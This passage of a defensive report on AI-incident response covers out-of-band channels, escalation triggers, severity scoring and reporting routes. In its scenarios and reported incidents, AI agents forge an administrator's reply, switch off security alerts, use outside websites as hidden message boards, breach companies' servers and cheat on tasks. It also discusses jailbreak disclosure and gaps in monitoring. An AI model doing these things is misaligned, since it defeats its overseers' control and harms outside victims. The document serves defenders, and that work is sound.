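These failures can also happen together. Suppose the developer in the bookkeeping example runs its chat, video calls, tickets and paging through the same single sign-on system, and the agent under test has gained administrator rights over that system. An AI assistant sorts the developer's security alerts and posts summaries in chat, using an account on the same system. The table covers one invented night and shows whether calling a known phone number would help.

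| Time | What happens | What the on-call lead believes | Would a phone call help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:12 | The assistant labels the login to the bookkeeping firm's server as expected traffic from a hacking test | Nothing is wrong | No, because she has no reason to call anyone |
| 03:05 | An engineer notices the login and posts in the incident chat, which the agent can read | Only colleagues are reading | Yes, if they discuss their plans by phone |
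| 03:10 | The lead asks an administrator to revoke the agent's credentials, and the agent answers "done" from his account | The agent is locked out | Yes, because the real administrator would say he has done nothing |
| 03:25 | The lead finds the agent still active and shuts off single sign-on, which also ends chat, video and paging | The agent is contained, but her team is unreachable | Yes, if she has the numbers outside the company's systems |
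| 04:00 | A manager calls it a test fault and decides not to tell the executives | The executives know | Only if she can call somebody above the manager |

The events at 03:05, 03:10 and 03:25 all happened because every tool relies on the same accounts. A second chat app would not help if staff logged in to it through the same single sign-on.

Switching to employees' own phones may not keep the attacker out either. LAPSUS$ sometimes broke into employees' personal accounts first, because people use them to recover work passwords. Both LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider also used SIM swapping, which moves a victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker controls. Calls to that number then reach the attacker instead of the employee.

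### Would a separate channel have helped in 2026?

The invented company loses 53 minutes before anyone has a reason to contact anyone, and most of the real delays in 2026 also occurred at this stage. The TechRadar piece reports that a fabricated tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police, sent on 18 July, went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. At OpenAI, the on-call staff understood a good deal about the incident on 27 June but let the run continue. No public account attributes any of these delays to a compromised channel.

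The objection is right that separate channels would have fixed little in 2026. A company that can make only one improvement should probably choose clearer escalation rules.

It is less convincing as a reason to do without a separate channel. The channel becomes useful once somebody has recognised the event, and on 13 July Hugging Face's responders were working while the agents held keys to their messaging platform. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence against needing one, because an intruder who only reads messages may leave little trace. A basic backup, such as a paper list of verified phone numbers, is inexpensive enough to be worthwhile even if it rarely helps.

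A separate channel can help people notice an incident if it carries alerts as well as conversation. MITRE ATT&CK recommends an alternative route for industrial alarms in case an attacker suppresses them or the normal route fails. On 3 October, OpenAI's agent switched off alerts to the security team. The team would still have received them if they had also travelled by a route the agent couldn't change. OpenAI is also working on a backstop that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time. This would work even if every message to staff failed.

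A separate channel can also shut out people who have useful information. Microsoft advises companies to share the plan for it with only a few people, which makes sense because intruders may join calls. But OpenAI's worst internal failure was that people who knew about the agents' message board were not part of the response. A small private call makes that more likely, because an engineer who saw something odd in May can't report it on a call she doesn't know about. One compromise is to discuss plans, such as which accounts to revoke and when, only on the separate channel. The ordinary intake can stay open to anyone with something to report, as long as the responders assume that the intruder can read it too.

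## Setting up and using an out-of-band channel

A company has to set up its out-of-band channel before it needs one. During a ransomware attack in 2019, the city of Baltimore told employees to open free Gmail accounts to keep working. The number of new accounts from one location set off Google's security alarms, and Google locked or deleted them all. Hudak (2022) describes the incident in *To OOB, or Not to OOB?*, a guide for incident responders that is more practical than most official advice.

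Official guidance covers most of the steps, though often only in a line or two. The fullest guidance is CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). CISA wrote it to help federal civilian agencies respond to human intruders, but most of its advice on communications also suits an AI developer.

### Listing what the normal channel depends on

The first step is to list everything the normal channel depends on, and then what each of those things depends on. Chat needs single sign-on, which needs an identity server and a few administrator accounts. Employees use chat on company laptops, which anyone who controls the device-management system can lock or wipe. Desk phones often run over the office network. The links to video calls are in the calendar, and the phone list is probably on the company wiki.

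If an intruder with administrator rights over one of these items could read, forge or stop the responders' messages, the backup can't use that item. Hudak applies this rule strictly. In a company that uses Microsoft 365 and Active Directory, the directory that holds employees' accounts, he doesn't count Teams or anything else that checks logins against that directory as out-of-band.

The list should also include AI assistants. NIST's standard incident response guide offers little help with these, because its current edition does not presume that defenders use AI (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). AI developers do use AI for defence, so they should list every assistant that joins calls, summarises chat, sorts alerts or reads calendars, and note which model it runs on.

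### Choosing a route that shares none of it

NIST defines out-of-band channels broadly. The examples in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* include physically separate network paths, direct access to a machine without a network, and the US Postal Service. Mail is too slow for communicating during an urgent incident, but it is a reasonable way to deliver a password in advance. MITRE ATT&CK suggests secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines, satellite links and dedicated emergency systems.

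Four routes are realistic for most developers. One is a separate cloud tenancy, which is a second cloud account with its own users, passwords and administrators. The ratings below are judgements and assume each route is set up properly.

| Route | Independence | Speed | Records | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | High on mobile phones; low on desk phones that use the company network | Minutes, usually one person at a time | Poor unless somebody takes notes | Low |
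| Encrypted messaging on separate devices | High if neither the app nor the device uses company accounts | Seconds once people have the device in hand | Good if the company turns off automatic deletion and can export messages | Moderate: devices, contracts and upkeep |
| Separate cloud tenancy | Fairly high, though one provider's outage can hit both tenancies | Minutes to log in | Best: files, logs and retention rules | Highest: licences and somebody to run it |
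| Meeting in person | Highest, if phones and laptops stay outside | Slow at night, quick in a shared office | Poor unless somebody takes notes | Little money, much time |

No single channel does everything responders need. Hudak's list includes email, chat, voice, one-way messages to all employees, file storage and a website for customers and the press. A sensible combination is phone calls to wake people, messaging on separate devices to run the response, and a small separate tenancy for files. CISA also wants a designated "war room", which can be an ordinary meeting room for people in the building.

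Mixing technologies also makes a single fault less likely to disable every route, and MITRE ATT&CK recommends it for this reason in its advice for industrial systems. For example, two messaging apps on the same phone give little protection if the phone has no signal.

Companies may already have part of an out-of-band channel. Hudak notes that business continuity teams often have separate systems for storms and other disasters, and that incident responders can borrow them. Responders should check the login first, since these systems may well use the company's single sign-on.

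### Enrolling people and keeping contacts offline

In its checklist, CISA asks for the name, phone number and email address of each key responder. The contact list should also include outside lawyers and forensic consultants. Hudak thinks the channel should be only for people who help with the response, though employees could opt in to one-way emergency messages. He cites a 2016 case in which an intruder reading the victim's email learned about the victim's outside response team and began targeting it.

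Responders need the list when company systems are down. NHIMG, a website on identity security, advises storing it offline or in a separately protected place. A printed card at home and a sealed copy at the office would be enough. Each card needs a date and an owner who replaces it when somebody leaves. Hudak also suggests tablets with the channel already set up, so nobody has to remember how to connect in the middle of the night.

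Hudak warns that if employees use their own phones to communicate during an incident, a court might make them hand over those phones in a lawsuit about it. Many organisations told him that they planned to use text messages or WhatsApp on employees' phones, but they often changed their minds when he explained this risk.

### Authenticating callers

Suppose somebody calls the on-call lead at 02:40, says he is the head of infrastructure and tells her to stand down. The voice proves little, because software can now imitate a person's voice. CISA's playbooks do not give a method for checking callers, but responders can use two from the FBI's advice to the public. *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends hanging up and calling a number found independently, and agreeing in advance on a secret word or phrase with relatives.

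With a call-back, the lead hangs up and dials the number on her card. This defeats a caller who displays a false number but not SIM swapping, so she also needs the phrase.

It is safer to give each responder a short list of numbered words on paper, and the lead a copy, than to use one phrase for the whole team. A single phrase is easier to remember, but an intruder could learn it by listening to one call. When a responder calls, the lead picks a number, the responder reads out the word, and both cross it off. The responder should then challenge the lead in the same way, because an intruder could just as easily pretend to be the lead. The company should hand out these lists in person, which fits NIST's suggestion of using out-of-band channels to deliver credentials and cryptographic keys.

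An order to stand down, restore an account or restart a run should probably come from two authenticated people, even if the first gives the correct word, since one person may be mistaken or under pressure. MITRE ATT&CK similarly recommends an out-of-band check before anyone acts on an emailed request for a password reset, a payment or access.

### Deciding who may activate the channel

Any on-call lead should be able to open the channel without asking permission, because she might have to send the request over the compromised chat. If she turns out to be wrong, the company will only have woken a few people unnecessarily.

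Hudak would make the switch automatic once an incident reaches high severity, or when there are signs that an intruder has reached the communication systems. This removes an awkward judgement, but it works only if someone has already rated the incident's severity correctly.

The company also needs deputies. CSF Tools' *SC-47*, which reproduces an entry from NIST's catalogue of security controls, recommends naming alternative decision makers in case the usual ones are unavailable, and defining what they may and may not do. A deputy might have the power to stop runs and revoke credentials but not to restart anything or speak to the press. Such limits make it easier for an executive to delegate.

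### Moving the discussion quietly

The lead now has to move her colleagues to the new channel without telling the intruder. She should call them rather than post "switching to the backup app" in chat or send a calendar invitation, which an AI assistant might read. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* recommends phone calls for this reason and also recommends that responders isolate affected systems in a coordinated way. An intruder who finds out may spread to other machines or set off the ransomware before the network goes offline.

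Under CISA's playbooks, responders should also phone the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and should not upload malware samples to public analysis services. An AI developer would make an equivalent mistake by pasting the containment plan into an assistant that runs on the suspect model.

People still slip back into the old channel because they work there. A joint advisory from several countries' cybersecurity agencies lists communicating over the same network where the response is taking place as a common mistake, according to Professional Security's *Cyber advisory on uncovering and remediating breaches*. Routine messages should continue in the ordinary chat, because an intruder who notices six security engineers stop posting at once may guess that they have moved elsewhere.

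Keeping the response secret can mean delaying it, and CISA acknowledges that the intruder stays in the system while defenders wait to understand the whole intrusion. The delay can be worthwhile with a human intruder, but the developer usually controls the machines that an agent under test runs on, so the lead should stop the run first and worry about secrecy afterwards. Secrecy matters more if the agent has left copies, credentials or messages somewhere the developer doesn't control.

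### Keeping records and returning to normal

Responders on the phone at night tend to leave few records. CISA wants them to document every step, build a timeline and keep incident data in storage that only the responders can open. The simplest arrangement is for one person on each call to write down the time, the decision, who made it and who confirmed that it was carried out. The responders should turn off disappearing messages. Hudak recommends asking the legal team beforehand what the company must keep, because a lawsuit may require it to preserve everything about the incident.

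Someone also has to decide when to return to ordinary channels. In CISA's ransomware checklist, a designated authority declares the incident over according to criteria set in advance. Under the playbooks, responders reset passwords and test systems thoroughly before putting them back online, then monitor them in case the intruder returns. For communications, that means checking the chat system for unknown administrators, forwarding rules and connected apps.

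The lead should announce the return over the out-of-band channel, since an intruder could forge the same announcement in chat. Afterwards the company copies the notes into its case file and replaces the word lists. It also replaces any phone number that may have leaked.

### A 30-person roster

The developer in the bookkeeping example has 30 people on its response roster: ten security responders (including the on-call lead), eight infrastructure engineers, four research leads, three executives, three lawyers and two press officers. Its backup channel is a messaging app on their phones. Before the incident, someone checks what the backup shares with the normal channel.

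| Shared dependency | People affected | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app uses the company login | 30 | Shutting off single sign-on also shuts off the backup | Accounts with their own passwords |
| The phone list is on the company wiki | 30 | Nobody can look up a number | Printed cards |
| An AI assistant joins every scheduled call | 30 | The plan ends up in a transcript on company systems | Unscheduled calls without the assistant |
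| The company manages the phones | 26 | An intruder with administrator rights can lock them | Separate phones for responders |
| The phones use one mobile operator | 26 | One outage cuts off most of the team | A second operator for the separate phones |

The first line shows the most common and most serious mistake. The company thought it could reach 30 people, but with single sign-on off it could reach none of them.

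After the repairs, the company works out how long it would take to assemble a quorum, the smallest group that can make the main decisions. It chooses five people: the on-call lead, a second security responder, an infrastructure engineer, an executive and a lawyer. Suppose the lead needs four minutes to find her card and phone, and half the people she calls at 02:30 answer. An unanswered call takes one minute and an answered one takes three, including checking the words. On average she makes one failed call for each person she reaches, so reaching each of the other four takes about four minutes. Assembling the quorum takes about 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 minutes.

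That average doesn't show how often an entire group would fail to answer, which is a bigger problem. There are only three executives and three lawyers, and each group has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that none of its members answers. On about 23% of nights (1 − 0.875²), at least one of these groups would be missing entirely, so there would be no quorum however many engineers answered.

The company makes three changes. It drops the lawyer from the quorum, since she can join later. It lets two of the research leads stop runs and revoke access if no executive answers. That makes five possible decision makers and cuts the chance of reaching none of them to about 3%. It also has the first person the lead reaches start making calls. Reaching a quorum now takes about 13 minutes: four to find the card, four to reach the first person, and about five for the two callers to reach one more person each.

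These numbers are invented, and they assume that people fail to answer independently of one another. A holiday or a network fault would break that assumption, and only drills would give the company real figures. The lead shouldn't wait 13 minutes to stop the agent. The quorum is for harder decisions, such as shutting off single sign-on for the whole company.

### Contacts at other organisations

Much of this also applies to people outside the company. CISA asks federal agencies to give it a primary and a secondary contact, each with a name, phone number and email address. A developer can exchange the same details with its regulators, cloud providers and evaluation firms, and with the platforms its agents are most likely to reach.

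The FBI's new cyber strategy also emphasises meeting potential partners before an incident, and aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying a partner from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company AttackIQ, argues that partners should agree on what evidence they can share, over which channels and with whom. Otherwise a fast warning may arrive without the technical details the recipient needs. The author has a commercial interest in recommending exercises, but July's events support her point about contacts, since OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as an ordinary customer.

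Contact lists made in advance won't cover everyone a developer needs to notify, because an incident can affect people the developer had no reason to list. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. According to ITPro, the websites OpenAI's agents used as message boards included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers.

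They may also not believe the call. "Our AI has been in your server" sounds like a scam, and real notifications on this scale give fraudsters a story to copy. The developer can use call-back in reverse, by giving the bookkeeper a reference number and asking her to call the security line listed on the developer's website, where staff can confirm the case. It should never ask her for a password.

### Reports from researchers and victims

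Outsiders sometimes know about an incident before the developer does. ITPro reports that six independent investigators alerted Reuters to the other websites that OpenAI's agents had used. Outside investigators like these need somewhere to send their findings.

The best evidence on how developers treat such reports concerns *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak may not have caused an incident yet, but the person who finds one faces much the same problem as someone who finds an escaped agent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted and sign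 a non-disclosure agreement that could bar them from ever publishing the finding, even after a fix.

Anthropic had a more open programme for reporting Claude Fable 5 jailbreaks that involve hacking. Anyone could submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers and publish once they had agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which gave no acknowledgement and no way to describe the method. SpaceXAI offered an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

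Both authors work with people who do this kind of testing, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, does such testing for developers, so they have an interest in better terms for testers. But an unanswered email is a plain failure, and any company can check its own inbox for one. They also suggest that a company may stay silent deliberately, because acknowledging a danger in writing creates a record that could help somebody sue it.

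In the long term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by a shared standard, alert every affected developer and hold back publication while the developers fix the problem. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has done a version of this in cybersecurity since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. FLARE-AI is at an early stage and relies on developers choosing to respond.

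A clearinghouse that withholds reports for months suits a flaw in a model, but it would be much too slow for a bookkeeper whose server an agent is using now. She needs a phone number or form that works without an account, a person who replies, and a safe way to send logs. She may not know whose agent it is, so the form should accept reports without a model name. *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests a dedicated support line, email address or platform when an incident could affect many people. That support line could also take initial incident reports.

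California's SB 53 directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report a critical safety incident. This could help someone whose report the developer has ignored.

### Confidential routes for staff

Employees need a way to get a report past a manager who blocks it. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to provide an internal process for anonymous reports. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom an employee has accused. The law also bars retaliation against employees who take such concerns to California's attorney general or a federal authority.

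These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only concerns about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who notices an odd message board might meet neither condition. A company that wants to hear from her should open its process to all staff and contractors and accept reports about smaller events.

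Monthly updates are also far too slow for a live incident. The confidential route is for people who have raised an alarm that was dismissed, or who are afraid to raise one. It should lead to someone outside the reporting line, such as a board member or external lawyer, and it shouldn't use the company login, which would identify the sender.

In the European Union, staff can report directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Office opened an encrypted whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language without giving their names, and to answer the Office's follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the Act. A message sent from a work laptop may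 still reveal who sent it, so staff should use their own devices.

### Hotlines for AI agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two hotlines had opened for AI agents to report other agents. One is the AI Contact Hotline, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research built after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The other, the AI Agent Hotline, accepts reports from people as well as agents and can make them public if the sender wishes, according to *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen* from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3.

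The idea has some experimental support. Cadena 3 describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. One found a way to cheat, and cheating spread quickly. About a quarter of the agents turned against the cheats, eventually outnumbering them 24 to 14. They checked the false proofs, warned others and complained to the organisers. When nobody responded, they used a bug-reporting tool to alert people.

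Agents in a real incident behaved quite differently. Cadena 3 quotes George Ingebretsen as saying that only five or six of the thousands of agents in the Hugging Face case considered reporting it, and none did. They had no hotline then, but a hotline doesn't help much if hardly any agents consider reporting. The hotlines had logged three calls when the Austrian newspaper Heute published *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. Two concerned an incident at Hugging Face. If that was the July attack, the calls came about two months too late to serve as a warning.

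An outside hotline also creates a security problem. Developers restrict an agent's communications because they don't fully trust it, and an agent that can send a report outside can also send credentials, confidential data or messages to other agents. A public report might reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it, or name a victim. The report could also contain hidden instructions aimed at an AI system that reads it.

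Hotlines may also receive false reports. Staff have no easy way to tell which agent sent a message, whether somebody told it what to write, or whether the sender is an agent at all. According to Heute, the AI Agent Hotline offers developers text to copy into their agents' instructions, which tells the agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misused logins. An agent with these instructions could send false reports during a hacking test, where it would see such signs constantly.

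Human reporters with AI tools have already caused a similar problem. Willison (2025) quotes a complaint from the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data. The project had received so many worthless AI-written security reports that it compared them to an attack meant to overload it, and it began instantly banning anyone who sent one. As of May 2025, it had not seen a valid report made with AI help. Models have since found many real flaws, so ignoring every AI-written report would now be a mistake, but someone still has to separate the valid reports from the worthless ones.

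A developer can get much of the benefit with less risk by giving agents a reporting tool inside the test environment. Reports would go to a log that a person reads and agents can't alter. The DeepMind agents used their bug tool in roughly this way. A report should prompt a check of independent records. It shouldn't by itself trigger a shutdown or an accusation, because an agent could then disrupt a rival's work with a false report.

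### The channel between the United States and China

Governments also need known contacts. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, China might take it for a deliberate attack. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system for such cases. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, either country could warn the other about a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or explain that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. The plan had few details at that point, and it wasn't clear how keen China was to implement it.

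The plan is no longer only a proposal. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

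For an announced channel to work, each government needs staff who can answer at any hour, in a language both sides understand, and who can quickly reach the developer concerned. Governments also need a way to prove that a warning is genuine, because a forged message about a rogue AI system could start the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in July, so for most of that time governments would have had nothing accurate to pass on, even with a perfect hotline.

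## Deciding what triggers escalation

An out-of-band channel is useful only if somebody decides to use it. OpenAI's on-call staff had working chat on 27 June 2026 and still let the run continue. Setting escalation triggers settles most of that decision in advance.

A trigger has to be something a tired person can check in a few minutes. The federal definition of a control incident makes a poor trigger because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which the on-call lead may not know for days. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) considers 27 possible criteria for escalation and rejects the actor's intent, partly because responders can rarely establish it when they first assess an event. Similarly, the World Health Organization (WHO) applies its notification rules whether a disease outbreak is natural or deliberate.

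"The agent connected to an address outside its permitted list" is a better trigger, but it requires a written list. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal agencies want operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action.

### Five kinds of trigger

The most obvious trigger is harm that has already occurred, such as a break-in to a stranger's server or an injury to a user. Nobody will blame the lead for escalating it. But waiting for harm delays escalation, and the developer may never see the harm.

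A company also needs triggers for precursors, which are events that make serious harm likely but haven't yet caused any. The theft of model weights is one example, because the thief can run the model on machines the developer can't monitor. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage.

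The lead should have a list of events to escalate every time, however minor they look. The WHO's rules are again a model, since they require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The list has to be short, or people will stop treating it as special. It should include stolen weights and any contact with a "canary", a decoy that an agent could reach only by leaving its permitted area, because innocent activity rarely sets off a well-placed canary.

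Several minor events can also warrant escalation when taken together. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access, notes on a package server and scanning inside the research network, each of which could seem minor on its own. An accumulation trigger would require staff to assess such events together once, say, three of them involve the same server within 30 days. DORA, the EU's law on technology failures at financial firms, already requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. For this to work at an AI developer, someone has to be responsible for the log and read it, since staff see only the events on their own shift.

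The last kind of trigger is the failure of a monitor. If the system that reads the agents' activity goes down, a lack of alerts is not evidence that nothing is wrong. The federal agencies want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity, The Vanguard USA reports. One way to catch an outage is to have each monitor send a regular "still working" message by a route that agents can't change, and to page the lead when a message doesn't arrive. This wouldn't reveal a monitor that is running but not checking the relevant activity. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions.

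### Severity levels and who may lower them

Once an event has met a trigger, the lead gives it a severity level. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* is an official precedent for this. It is a public version of the scoring system the US government built for cyber incidents. The user picks an answer in each category and gets a score, and US-CERT recommends that organisations change the options and values to suit their own needs.

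The demo counts any unanswered category as zero and warns that the score is inaccurate until every category has an answer. If a developer copied this method, the form would give its lowest scores when the lead knows least, such as at 02:30, when she doesn't know most of the answers. It's safer to score an unknown at the worst plausible value and correct it later.

The table below is a suggestion for the developer in the bookkeeping example. The times are judgements, and a legal deadline may be shorter.

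| Level | Example | Whom to tell | How fast | Who may lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent tries a blocked web address once and moves on | The team that owns the run, through the shared log | Next working day | The on-call lead |
| Moderate | An agent probes the sandbox repeatedly but stays inside | The on-call lead | 30 minutes | The lead and a second responder who doesn't work on that run |
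| High | Agents in separate runs exchange messages, or a monitor fails during a risky run | The lead, the head of security and a research lead | 15 minutes, after stopping the run | The head of security, in writing |
| Severe | An agent logs in to the bookkeeping firm's server | Everyone above, an executive, a lawyer and the firm | 15 minutes inside the company; the firm within an hour if possible | An executive and the head of security together |
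| Critical | Somebody steals the weights, or a copy of the agent runs where the developer can't stop it | Everyone above, the chief executive, a board member and government contacts | At once, by the out-of-band channel | Nobody during the response; afterwards, the board member |

Anyone may raise a level, but lowering one requires more people to agree as the stakes rise. This is because the pressure is usually to lower it: the research team wants to resume its run, and everyone working on the incident in the middle of the night hopes the problem is smaller than it looks. The message board that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June would be rated High in this table, so the on-call staff could not have decided alone to continue the run.

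Whoever lowers an event's level should write down the evidence for doing so. Failing to reproduce the event is weak evidence, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which the NIST workshop identified as an obstacle to investigating incidents. Everyone who heard about the event at the higher level should also hear why the level was lowered. Otherwise they may do unnecessary work, such as rebuilding a server.

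### Testing escalation criteria on ten incidents

Nobody had tested AI escalation criteria against real incidents before April 2026, according to Gomez and colleagues, who work at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. They built a set of eight criteria from laws and from practice in health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. The criteria are for deciding when governments need to coordinate across borders, so a company can't adopt them unchanged. The assessor works through them in order:

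1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take model weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
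5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor checks whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society.
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

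There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate, and it applies when the third criterion is met or when severe harm crosses borders. "Alert" means they should share information or offer support, typically after a near-miss. "Discard" means no international response is needed, though a company might still have much to do.

The researchers then checked, for each of ten incidents, whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

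| Incident | Result | Main reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code to speed up espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| Security researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, holding 1.5 million login tokens | Alert | Near-miss with little actual harm |
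| ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
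| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was a chance to detect the danger, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |

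The criteria worked well for sudden, serious events in which AI's part was easy to identify. They were harder to apply to the deepfakes and the psychological harm, because nobody can say whether one conversation caused a breakdown that would not have happened otherwise, and one image or chat rarely looks severe. The assessors could still apply the criteria to both cases because the fourth let them consider thousands of small events as one.

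The paper scores these two cases inconsistently. It reports that both escalated because their combined severity was high enough, but also that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's own descriptions. Both reached Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding categories up. So the assessors seem to have escalated by judgement, because regulators had plainly treated the harm as severe. They may well have been right, but another team using the same scale could have rated the cases "alert".

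The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the steps. Help with such a weapon triggers immediate escalation under the third criterion, but only after the assessor has established under the first that AI was a cause. Early in a real plot, nobody may know that. A company would do better to check its always-escalate list first and investigate the cause afterwards.

The school shooting matters more to a developer than the word "discard" suggests, because the developer's internal triggers need to cover a user who appears to be planning violence, even when no AI system has malfunctioned.

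### Why existing rules would miss some incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace the missed incidents to four features of current rules, mainly the EU AI Act and SB 53. On their reading, both laws mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred, which is too late when model weights are stolen. Both also treat incidents individually, so 6,700 images an hour would not count as one large incident.

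A third problem is that some legal thresholds are hard to apply under pressure. The EU Act covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer can't tell from a log whether one has occurred. SB 53 has precise numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but they are so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them. DORA's thresholds are somewhere in between and include more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two EU countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests that frameworks define measurable stand-ins for the legal terms before an incident happens.

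The fourth feature is the assumption that every incident has a beginning and an end, which psychological harm spread across a large population doesn't.

All four reflect the same requirement, that a trigger needs a definition of the harm and somebody who holds the data. Existing severity scales have no proper category for emotional dependence, for instance, so it can't reach a threshold however much of it occurs. The scales also don't adjust for who is affected, although a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to a user who already has psychosis. And developers don't always hold the data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors found the Russian influence campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

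Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently. All ten incidents were also notable enough for somebody to document them, so the test shows what the criteria might miss but very little about how many trivial events they would escalate, and a developer with a million agent runs a day needs to know both.

### Tolerances for harms without a start date

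OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a *standing condition*, a continuous harm across a large population with no single event to report. A trigger based on its presence alone would fire constantly, but without that trigger nobody would escalate it.

One proposal is *tolerance-based monitoring*, which banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every week and escalates when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. Developers and regulators would first agree on the categories, then measure them continuously, and only then set the tolerances. Agreeing on categories comes first because the companies don't yet count the same thing. For example, Anthropic measured "disempowerment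 potential", which overlaps with OpenAI's categories but doesn't match them. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of one million users each week, and 700 normally show the signs. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 26, the square root of 700. Allowing for three times that variation sets the limit at about 780, which chance alone would rarely exceed.

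The baseline needs protection too. If the true count rises by 1% a week, it passes 780 after about 11 weeks. But if the developer resets the baseline to the latest count every week, each rise is only seven or eight users and the trigger may never fire. A fixed baseline that only an outside body can change would prevent this. A second limit on the total would also prevent it, and is justified because 500,000 people in trouble every week is serious even if the number is stable.

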